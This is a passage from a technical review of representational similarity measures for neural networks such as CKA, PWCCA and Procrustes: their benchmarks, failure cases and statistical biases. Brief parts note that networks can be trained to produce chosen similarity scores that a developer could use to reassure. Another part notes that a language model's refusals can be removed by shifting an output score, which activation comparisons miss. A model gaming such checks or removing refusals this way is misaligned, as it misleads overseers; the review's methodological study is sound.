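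The seed test checks specificity. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seeds and compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. They expected the same layer in two models to be close. With PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. With CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 in its own model. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished a change of layer from a change of seed once the layers were four or five apart.

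Ding and colleagues suggest that PWCCA's result arises because different seeds add noise, particularly to unimportant components, while layers of the same network tend to preserve those components from one to the next. A measure that gives these components a lot of weight will therefore rate layers within a network as similar and separate networks as different.

The deletion test checks sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a BERT layer, smallest first, and trained a probe on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They also measured the distance between the original layer and the reduced one. They counted a deletion as detectable only if this distance exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds.

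| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection (last layer) | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA could detect the change, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. This can happen because CKA after a deletion is the square root of the kept components' share of the sum of the squared variances, so it stays high as long as the few largest components remain. In model A, deleting the two smaller components leaves CKA at 0.996 and Procrustes overlap at 0.95.

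PWCCA detected the deletions earliest, despite having a high threshold. The threshold was high because, in the seed test, changing the seed moved layer 7 further than any change of depth did. So PWCCA fails the specificity test and CKA fails the sensitivity test, for opposite reasons.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

These two tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues built benchmarks to replace the intuitions with measurements. Each benchmark has a set of representations and a score for what each one can do, such as the accuracy of a probe. The most accurate representation serves as the reference. For every other representation, the researchers record the gap between its accuracy and the reference's, and its distance from the reference under the similarity measure. They then compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

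Suppose the reference has an accuracy of 80% and three other representations have 79%, 72% and 63%. A measure that places them in that order, from nearest to furthest, has a Spearman rank correlation of 1, regardless of the exact distances. A correlation of 0 means the distances give no information about that order.

The benchmarks contain 30,480 examples. Some benchmarks vary layer depth or the number of deleted components, and use probe accuracy as the standard. Others vary only the seeds and use accuracy on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in training. The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over layers where the researchers tested several.

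| What varies | Standard | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer depth, BERT | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer depth, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
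| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| Training seed and layer depth, image classifiers | Probe: 100 image classes | 0.507 | 0.485 | – |
| Training seed and layer depth, image classifiers | Probe: house numbers | 0.372 | 0.363 | – |
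| Training seed, image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.057 | 0.060 | – |

(Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image classifiers, which had more units than there were inputs.)

CKA does best when depth varies, and PWCCA does best when small components disappear, which confirms the two simple tests. Procrustes distance is usually close to the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for better measures. It averages 0.580 over the language benchmarks, only slightly higher than CKA at 0.557 and PWCCA at 0.544. These averages also depend on the mix of benchmarks, and more tests of depth would have favoured CKA.

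All three measures predicted out-of-distribution accuracy poorly when Ding and colleagues varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They trained 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. No measure's distances were a good guide to which models would be accurate on antonyms, and for numerical reasoning most of the correlations were indistinguishable from zero. The results for 100 image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted image were just as weak. For images with altered contrast, the correlation was negative (−0.145 for CKA and −0.225 for Procrustes). Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little, or that differences from two sources of randomness are harder to separate. They published these cases as a challenge for future measures.

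### Is a different seed a real difference?

The HANS benchmark complicates the case against PWCCA. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. HANS contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it relies on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

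Ding and colleagues measured similarity only on ordinary sentences, but the distances still predicted part of this variation. PWCCA predicted it best, followed by Procrustes and then CKA. This ordering was statistically significant in the later layers but not consistently in the earlier ones. The gap between PWCCA and CKA was widest in the last layer, where the correlation was 0.574 for PWCCA and 0.192 for CKA. In layer 7, all three correlations were roughly 0.65.

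The seed test treated sensitivity to a change of seed as a fault, but here the same kind of sensitivity picked up real differences in how the models generalise. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their first intuition needed refining. The layer-matching test has the same problem, because it also assumes that networks from different random starts should look alike. So does the detection threshold in the deletion test, which treats the distance between seeds as the size of a negligible change.

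The results may be compatible. In the seed test, the two BERT models were pretrained separately, so their small directions could differ by chance from the start. The HANS models all came from one parent and started with identical small directions, so any difference in them arose during fine-tuning. The benchmarks that varied both seeds fit this explanation, since PWCCA came last on both language tasks, though by small margins. If this explanation is right, the usual reason for ignoring small directions is weaker when a developer compares a fine-tuned model with its own parent.

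### The ReSi benchmark

Ding and colleagues tested five measures on a few kinds of model. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets covering language, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Most of ReSi's six tests compare the last hidden layers of different models.

Two of the tests use the models' predictions as the standard. They check whether models with more distant representations also differ more in accuracy, or in their outputs on individual inputs. Comparing outputs is stricter, because two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

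The other four tests use models designed to differ in a known way. In three, models trained under the same conditions should look more alike than models trained under different ones. The conditions vary in how many training labels are random, how often an artificial clue gives away the answer, or how heavily the training data have been altered to make the model robust. In the last test, layers of one network should become less similar as they get further apart.

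The table shows the results for BERT models classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The rows on accuracy, outputs and layer order give Spearman correlations. The other three rows give a score that equals 1 if every pair of models from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Best of the 24 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.35 (uniformity difference) |
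| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.56 (rank similarity) |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.99 (aligned cosine) |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 (three neighbourhood measures) |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 (distance correlation) |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (PWCCA) |

Four different kinds of measure score best in the first five rows. Uniformity difference compares how evenly two models spread out their inputs, rank similarity and the other neighbourhood measures compare which inputs lie closest together, and aligned cosine compares activations after the best rotation. Distance correlation is closely related to CKA and uses distances between inputs. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but does badly on everything else. Its negative correlations mean that models that were further apart by this measure tended to behave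 more alike.

SVCCA, which drops the smallest directions, had a correlation of 0.47 with differences in outputs, while PWCCA had a correlation of −0.32. This suggests that small directions mostly added noise in these BERT models, which fits the explanation above because the models came from separate pretraining runs.

PWCCA instead did better than SVCCA on some tests of ResNet18, an image classifier. It scored 0.99 at detecting which models had learned from artificial clues, compared with 0.55 for SVCCA. On the test for altered training data, PWCCA scored 0.90 and SVCCA 0.40. The small directions that SVCCA discards may have held evidence of how these networks were trained. Other directions must have held it too, because CKA did as well as PWCCA on both tests despite giving the small directions little weight.

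ReSi can't isolate the effect of small directions, because its 24 measures differ in many other ways. For example, two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to the same overall size. On BERT models trained with random labels, the version that rescales scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86. Klabunde and colleagues also note that they can't fully control what their models learn, so two models from the same group may still work differently internally.

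### Whether any measure wins

No measure performs best across all of ReSi's tests. CKA ranks first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for graph models. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure that compares each input's nearest neighbours, ranks first for image models. Procrustes distance ranks in the top half for all three. Results also vary between language models. CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06 for BERT but 0.48 for SmolLM2, a newer language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

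Which measure performs best can also depend on the standard used to judge it. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 image models to see which measures agreed best with similarities in the models' behaviour on 20 datasets. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for a form of linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. Some of the models were untrained, and Procrustes was especially good at telling these from trained ones. That easy distinction may explain part of its success, and Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences between models.

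In the same study, soft matching, which pairs up individual units, was the best measure for telling architecture families apart. But architecture had little effect on the models' behaviour, so a researcher who chose a measure for how well it separates families could end up with one that tracks behaviour less well. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also tested how well measures separate model families, and RSA came first.

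Newer measures handle some of the hard cases better. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, argue that comparing one layer at a time leaves out information. Their method converts each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities for a random walk, in which a step from one input to another is more likely if the layer represents them similarly. Multiplying the probability tables for several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. The method then compares the combined tables of two networks the way CKA compares Gram matrices to produce the final score.

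On the language tasks where every measure had failed Ding and colleagues' test, the new method raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning. On ReSi, its correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, the highest of any measure for both models. But for ResNet18 it reached only 0.17, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA, and Khandait and Gerken report mixed results on graphs. The method predicted differences in accuracy best with layers spread across the whole network, and differences in outputs best with the deepest layers. Someone comparing two new models would have to choose layers without knowing which would work.

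## How scores and behaviour can change independently

Benchmarks such as ReSi show how well similarity scores follow behaviour on average. A score that does well on average can still be badly wrong about a particular pair of models, and researchers have constructed such pairs. In some, CKA is very low even though the two models give the same outputs. Other pairs give nearly the same outputs from unrelated representations, or different outputs from identical activations.

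### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some of the inputs move together. Take a centred activation matrix, leave a fraction ρ of its rows where they are, and add the same vector to all the others. As that vector gets longer, the CKA between the original matrix and the shifted one approaches

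limit = ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/a × √D

Here m is the average activation of the unmoved inputs, and a is the average squared length of all the inputs' original activations. D is the participation ratio, (Σᵢλᵢ)² / Σᵢλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the original activations along their i-th principal component.

The first factor is close to 0 when few inputs are unmoved and reaches 1 when half are. The second is small if the unmoved inputs are scattered around the overall centre, and larger if they form a cluster of their own. D is the effective number of components that share the variance. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and the number of units if the variance is spread evenly across all components.

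With a tenth of the inputs left in place, a second factor of 0.2 and D = 25, the limit is 0.111 × 0.2 × 5, or about 0.11, even though every input keeps its exact position relative to the others in its group.

The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. Once the shift is long enough, a single component dominates the new Gram matrix, and that component depends only on which inputs moved. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original representation separated those inputs from the rest.

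A single outlier is a special case because, after centring, moving one input has the same effect as moving all the others in the opposite direction. If there are 10,000 inputs, D is 25 and the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 0.0005.

None of this has to affect the model's output. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift, that layer computes the same values as before. A linear classifier also makes the same decisions if the shift runs parallel to its boundary.

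Procrustes overlap has a similar weakness. Its limit is the square root of the first two factors, or 0.15 in the example. Mean CCA, by contrast, hardly changes, because any combination of units at right angles to the shift keeps its old values. When there are more inputs than units, at most one canonical correlation can fall below 1, so the score for a 1,000-unit layer stays at or above 0.999.

Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away. They then shifted the second cube in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2; the formula's limit for this case is 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2, except when the kernel was very narrow. They suspect that such a narrow kernel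 captures only trivial relationships, and Kornblith and colleagues had found very narrow kernels less informative in their own tests.

Whether the low score is a mistake depends on what similarity should mean. Davari and colleagues regard the two versions as similar because each cube keeps its shape and a flat boundary still separates the two cubes. But the overall geometry changes, as the gap between the cubes rises from about 0.4% of the total variance to 88% after a shift of 50 units. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so its low score correctly reflects that change but is a poor guide to whether a classifier would still work.

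The same thing happened with real activations. Davari and colleagues recorded the activations of a small image classifier's last layer before the output on 10,000 training images. A linear classifier could separate the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then shifted all the images of one class in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still separate the classes in both versions with over 90% accuracy.

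Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther. In a rough calculation from the same algebra, with D at 25, CKA falls to about 0.7 when a tenth of the inputs move by 1.5 times the typical distance from the centre. For the same drop, a single input out of 10,000 would have to move by 45 times that distance.

### A few inputs can dominate CKA

Outliers of this kind can arise in ordinary training. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied a pattern in very deep or wide image classifiers. In a heatmap of the CKA between every pair of layers, a long run of consecutive layers often forms a bright block, with CKA close to 1 between all of them, so these layers appear to do little.

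Nguyen and Kornblith had earlier shown with Raghu that the layers in a block share one very large principal component. The new study traced this component to a small group of images that lay orders of magnitude further along it than the median image. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did.

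When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images that most dominated the component, the block disappeared in all three networks they checked. In one, leaving out 1% was enough. So the high CKA across dozens of layers reflected how the network handled a few backgrounds, and gave little information about the other images.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the block by penalising networks during training whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance. This did not hurt accuracy, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly.

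A heatmap can also stay the same while the representations behind it change. In a network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the heatmap looked much the same from epoch 20 onwards, but the dominant images and the layers' similarity to the final network kept changing long after that. Comparing two checkpoints by their heatmaps would miss this change, but computing CKA directly between the checkpoints would reveal it.

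These were large networks trained on small image datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues left language models to future work. Still, the check takes little enough compute to run on any model, since it only involves removing the inputs with the largest activations and computing CKA again.

### Training a network to produce a chosen score

Davari and colleagues also tried to control CKA. They took a trained image classifier and trained it further, both to keep its outputs close to the original network's and to make its CKA heatmap match a target they chose. Whenever accuracy on held-out images dropped too far, the procedure gave more weight to keeping the outputs close.

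| Target heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers trained networks to produce similarity heatmaps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another experiment, they trained wide networks to match a narrow network's heatmap. Accuracy was 93.7% to 93.9% before this training and 93.2% to 94.1% after.

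Training did not specify how the network should change its CKA. In the version with high CKA between all layers, Davari and colleagues found that part of a single class had moved away from the rest of the data in the last hidden layer, which is the kind of shift their theorem describes.

The experiment shows that CKA can be high or low at almost the same accuracy, but not that such cases are common, because it optimised CKA directly, which normal training doesn't do. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of whether behaviour is the same.

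Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on CKA as a measure, and that some of the shifts they study may not come up in many applications. They urge caution, especially when nobody controls or knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. They recommend using several measures and asking what kind of similarity each one captures. The manipulation result matters more for safety claims than for ordinary research, because a developer might have a reason to publish a reassuring score.

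### Rewriting coordinates without changing the function

A network's activations can also change while its function stays exactly the same, as long as the next layer's weights compensate. Studies from 2026 used changes like this to test similarity measures on pairs of networks known to compute the same function.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rewrote three standard image classifiers by multiplying each unit by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusting the other weights to compensate. He made 50 rewritten copies of each network and compared their last hidden layer with the original's on 25,000 images. A measure unaffected by the rewrite would give 1.

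| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Distance correlation | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.970 |

(Armenta lists Procrustes overlap under the name Bures similarity.)

None of these measures is invariant to stretching some units more than others, so none gives exactly 1. Mean CCA and PWCCA would give exactly 1, but SVCCA would not because of its variance cutoff.

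CKA still ranked the pairs sensibly. It was between 0.36 and 0.54 for two networks with different architectures, and below 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. The absolute number is harder to interpret, because a rewrite that doesn't change the network's function can lower CKA to 0.90. A narrower range of random factors would have kept the scores closer to 1. Random rescaling is probably a smaller problem when comparing a model with its parent, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's coordinates and there is no obvious reason it would rescale units at random.

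Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours can also change while a model's predictions stay the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied invertible linear maps to the last hidden layer of a small image classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel them, which left every prediction unchanged. A map that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37% of images a new nearest neighbour. In a digit classifier, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after such a change had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of members in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.72. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but an overlap of 0.72 means that about eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same.

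Rotations do not change cosines, distances or CKA, but they can affect any method that treats units one at a time. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested one such method, parallel analysis, on five language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Parallel analysis estimates how many principal components are meaningful by shuffling each unit's activations separately across the inputs and counting only the components that are larger than those of the shuffled data.

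The made-up layer shows how a rotation can affect this count. Its two components have squared singular values of 36 and 4, while each unit's squared activations add up to 20. Shuffling removes the correlation between the units on average, which leaves two components of size 20, so the real component of size 36 stands out. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that each unit carries one component, keeps the real components the same but changes the shuffled ones. These are now also of size 36 and 4 on average, so nothing stands out.

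Karasan used the count to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Using three collections of documents, he rotated each model's activations in five ways that preserved its function. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of passages and the decision changed for 26%. The count usually changed only slightly, by a median of 2 from a typical starting count of 39. Repeating the shuffling without a rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions, so chance in the shuffling doesn't explain why decisions changed. Two alternative scores based on the Gram matrix changed by less than one part in ten million, and they distinguished passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the count did.

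Cain suggests either using only measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear map or first rescaling all the components to the same variance, which is known as whitening. But CKA on whitened activations is mean squared CCA, so both options have CCA's problems with noise and wide layers.

Armenta proposes replacing activations with a "knowledge matrix", which describes how each part of an input contributes to each output score. The matrix depends only on the network's function around that input, so rewriting the hidden layers without changing that function doesn't change the matrix. But in a test of detecting images altered to fool a small classifier, ordinary activations did better than the matrix with five of the six detectors.

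### Similar outputs from different representations

In all of these rewrites, a simple linear map relates the old activations to the new ones. Two models with similar outputs may have no such map between their activations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that turn their last hidden layer f(x) into probabilities with the rule

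p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where g(y) is a vector that the model learns for each possible output y. This covers most image classifiers, and also language models, where each y is a possible next token. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their last layers differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations and output vectors are varied enough. CCA between them would then be 1.

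Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They measured the difference between two models' outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical. For any KL divergence above 0, however small, there are two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose representations are far from any linear match.

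KL divergence can miss such differences because it gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose two models both begin their reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99.98% of the time. The first gives "Sure" a probability of 0.019% and "Please" 0.001%, and the second reverses these. The KL divergence is only 0.0005, but "Sure" is 19 times as likely in the first model as in the second. The last hidden layer also has to encode these relative probabilities, so it can differ a lot between the models.

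The proof turns this into a general construction. Both models group their inputs into clusters, one for each output, but the second model has the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers, so the KL divergence falls while the activations remain unchanged. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

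Nielsen and colleagues found a similar result in two image classifiers with the same design and training data. One placed its cluster of trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed it between cars and horses. Their losses on test images were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predicted probabilities were not nearly identical. The experiment therefore shows that models with similar performance can have different representations. The stronger claim, that this can happen even when the probabilities are nearly identical, rests on the proof and simulation. Both classifiers also had only two units in the last layer, which left little room to arrange ten classes.

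They then defined a distance between outputs that does guarantee similar representations. It compares log-probabilities, so an unlikely output can matter as much as a likely one. Its main term is

max over y of SDₓ[log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y)]

SDₓ is the standard deviation across inputs. The scaling factor ψ(y) is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), where y₀ is a fixed reference output, and ψ′(y) is the same quantity computed for the second model. The full distance is the largest of several such terms, including one that swaps the roles of inputs and outputs.

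If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units. Dissimilarity is measured after each model's activations have passed through its own output vectors, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no correspondence. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For a layer with 1,152 units, like the one Chopra studied, ε would have to be below about 0.0004. Even the two-unit image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be informative. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer and the output vectors, not earlier layers.

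### The same accuracy after different training

Small networks can keep traces of their training history long after their accuracies become almost equal. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) describes pairs of digit classifiers that started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

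Of 20 pairs, 16 reached the target of at least 97% accuracy for both networks and a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. At that point, the average CKA over two of their layers was 0.861. Mutlu continued the shared training of five pairs to 50,000 updates. Their CKA fell from 0.847 after 10,000 updates to 0.810 at the end, but with only five pairs this decline could be chance. The result also held when the two phases used upright and rotated versions of all ten digits.

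The difference in CKA did not mean that one network had lost information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear probes on the activations from all 20 pairs after 10,000 updates. With 500 labelled examples per digit, probe accuracy differed between the two histories by at most 0.1 points on average. With 50 examples, the gap was 0.58 points, so one arrangement of the information was slightly easier to learn from.

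But the networks in each pair didn't behave in quite the same way. After 10,000 updates, their average error rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, and they disagreed on 2.7% of the test images, close to the maximum of 2.9% possible with those error rates. Most of each network's mistakes must therefore have been on images that the other got right. CKA may have reflected a real difference in behaviour that didn't show up in their accuracy.

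The experiment also has no pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the individual images in a different sequence. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reversed order and how much would arise from any variation in training.

### Identical activations, different behaviour

High similarity doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained image classifier and those of an untrained network. The untrained network had learned nothing, so its filters (the small patterns that such layers respond to) were very different from the trained network's, and linear probes confirmed that the two networks' features were not equally useful.

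A model's behaviour can change while the activations in every hidden layer stay identical, if the change affects only the output layer. Suppose a developer lowers the output score for "Sorry" by a fixed amount, so that a language model stops refusing. Every similarity measure gives a perfect score when the old and new versions process the same text. The activations diverge only if each version continues from its own replies, because the two are then processing different text. A comparison on fixed prompts detects such a change only if it includes the output scores.

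Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related limit on measures that use only activations. The theorem concerns whether training on two tasks that share a network up to its output layer would change that layer in similar ways. For each example, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output weights. A task's Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over its examples, and the alignment A between two tasks is the cosine similarity between their Fisher matrices.

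For any measure M that depends only on the two sets of activations Z₁ and Z₂, the theorem guarantees that there are two tasks and a shared set of inputs for which

Z₁ = Z₂, so M(Z₁, Z₂) = M(Z₁, Z₁), but A(1, 2) = 0 and A(1, 1) = 1

The measure scores the two tasks as identical, even though their updates to the output layer have nothing in common.

The proof uses tasks with separate labels. Suppose the first task chooses between labels A and B, and the second between C and D. Each assigns probability only to its own labels. The gradient for an example is the activation multiplied by the error, where the error is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. An error on the first task might be (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), and one on the second (0, 0, −0.3, 0.3). The inner product of these errors is 0, so the gradients are at right angles even if the activations are identical. Therefore, no formula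 can convert CKA into this alignment for every pair of tasks, and Sweeney shows the same for RSA and SVCCA.

This result concerns future updates to the output layer, and it shows that bad cases exist without showing how common they are. It does not prove that activations can't predict behaviour, and Sweeney explicitly does not claim that CKA is always uninformative.

Sweeney also tested the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The prompts ended with "The answer is", and each version of the task used a different pair of answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The model processes text from left to right, so its activations just before the answer were the same in every version. He fine-tuned the model on each version and measured how much this helped on the others.

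Activation similarity was the same for every pair, so it picked the most helpful of the five other versions 20% of the time, the same rate as guessing. A method that combined activations with errors was right 66.7% of the time, and one that used errors alone was right 72.2% of the time. But on 100 ordinary text domains, where the activations did vary, activation similarity found the best source of training data among 24 candidates 46.3% of the time, about as often as the combined method (45.7%).

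## How sample size, inputs and choice of layer move a score

A CKA score of 0.9 can come from two nearly identical layers or from two unrelated ones. To interpret it, we need to know how many inputs the researchers used, how similar those inputs were to each other, how wide the layers are, and whether the researchers picked the layers after seeing the scores.

### Scores for random numbers

Suppose we fill two matrices with independent random numbers, with one row per input and one column per unit. The matrices are unrelated, so their similarity should be close to 0. CKA is close to 0 when there are many more inputs than units, but it approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

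Two wide layers with random activations can get a high similarity score because of the diagonals of their Gram matrices, which hold each input's squared length. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so the entries for pairs of different inputs are small compared with the diagonal. Both Gram matrices then resemble the same diagonal matrix, and the cosine similarity between them is high.

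*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the expected size of CKA's numerator for unrelated representations. This implies a chance score of roughly d/(n + d) for CKA. The chance score for mean squared CCA is d/(n − 1), up to a maximum of 1.

| Units per input | Linear CKA by chance | Mean squared CCA by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
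| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In real layers, a few components have most of the variance, which reduces the bias in CKA. Its chance score then depends on the effective number of components (D from the previous section) instead of the number of units. With D = 25, unrelated layers would score about 0.20 on 100 prompts and 0.02 on 1,000. Concentrated variance doesn't reduce the bias in CCA, because CCA counts every component equally. For two unrelated layers of 1,152 units, mean squared CCA would still be about 0.58 on 2,000 prompts, although that is enough prompts to avoid the guaranteed perfect score described earlier.

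The bias also affects related representations. If half of every unit's variance came from a signal that both models share, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With eight units per input, it would be about 0.92, barely higher than the 0.89 for unrelated layers.

Other measures respond differently to the same random data. In simulations for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Procrustes similarity rose with width and PWCCA reached its maximum, while SVCCA barely changed because it kept a small, fixed number of components. RSA stayed near 0 at every width. So CKA and RSA can disagree completely about two wide layers even when the layers are unrelated.

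### Removing the bias

The usual correction for CKA leaves out the diagonal. Song and colleagues derived it in 2012 for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the measure of statistical dependence in CKA's numerator. Set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to 0, and write kᵢ and lᵢ for the totals of their i-th rows and k and l for their grand totals. Then

HSIC(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ/(n − 2) + kl/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

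debiased CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The terms with row and grand totals replace centring. For unrelated representations, the numerator averages 0, so individual scores can fall slightly below 0.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out that researchers who compare networks with brains typically have many more features than samples, yet some still publish results from the biased version of centered kernel alignment (CKA). Murphy et al. recommend using debiased CKA, with random data and shuffled data as controls.

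Having too few units has the opposite effect. Neuroscientists can record only some of the cells in a brain region, and Kang and colleagues show that this lowers both CKA and their ten-component version of CCA. With few cells, the smaller principal components mix together and no longer match those of the full population. This can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulation, model 1 matched the brain on its three largest components and model 2 matched it on the next three. Model 2 was more similar to the full population, but with 30 simulated cells and 200 stimuli, model 1 scored higher.

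*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun et al., 2025) proposes a version of CKA that corrects for both missing inputs and missing units at once. Researchers who study language models can read every unit, so a shortage of inputs is usually their bigger problem.

### Comparing with shuffled inputs

Formulas like Song's exist for only a few measures. A permutation baseline works for any of them, because it estimates the chance score from the data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends this procedure:

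1. Compute the score s with the inputs in matching order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in one model faces a random input in the other, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this with 200 different shuffles.
4. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st lowest as the threshold τ. About 5% of the scores lie above it.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.85, and 0.89 if the threshold is 0.10. A perfect score normally stays at 1. The share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as s is also a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the representations were unrelated.

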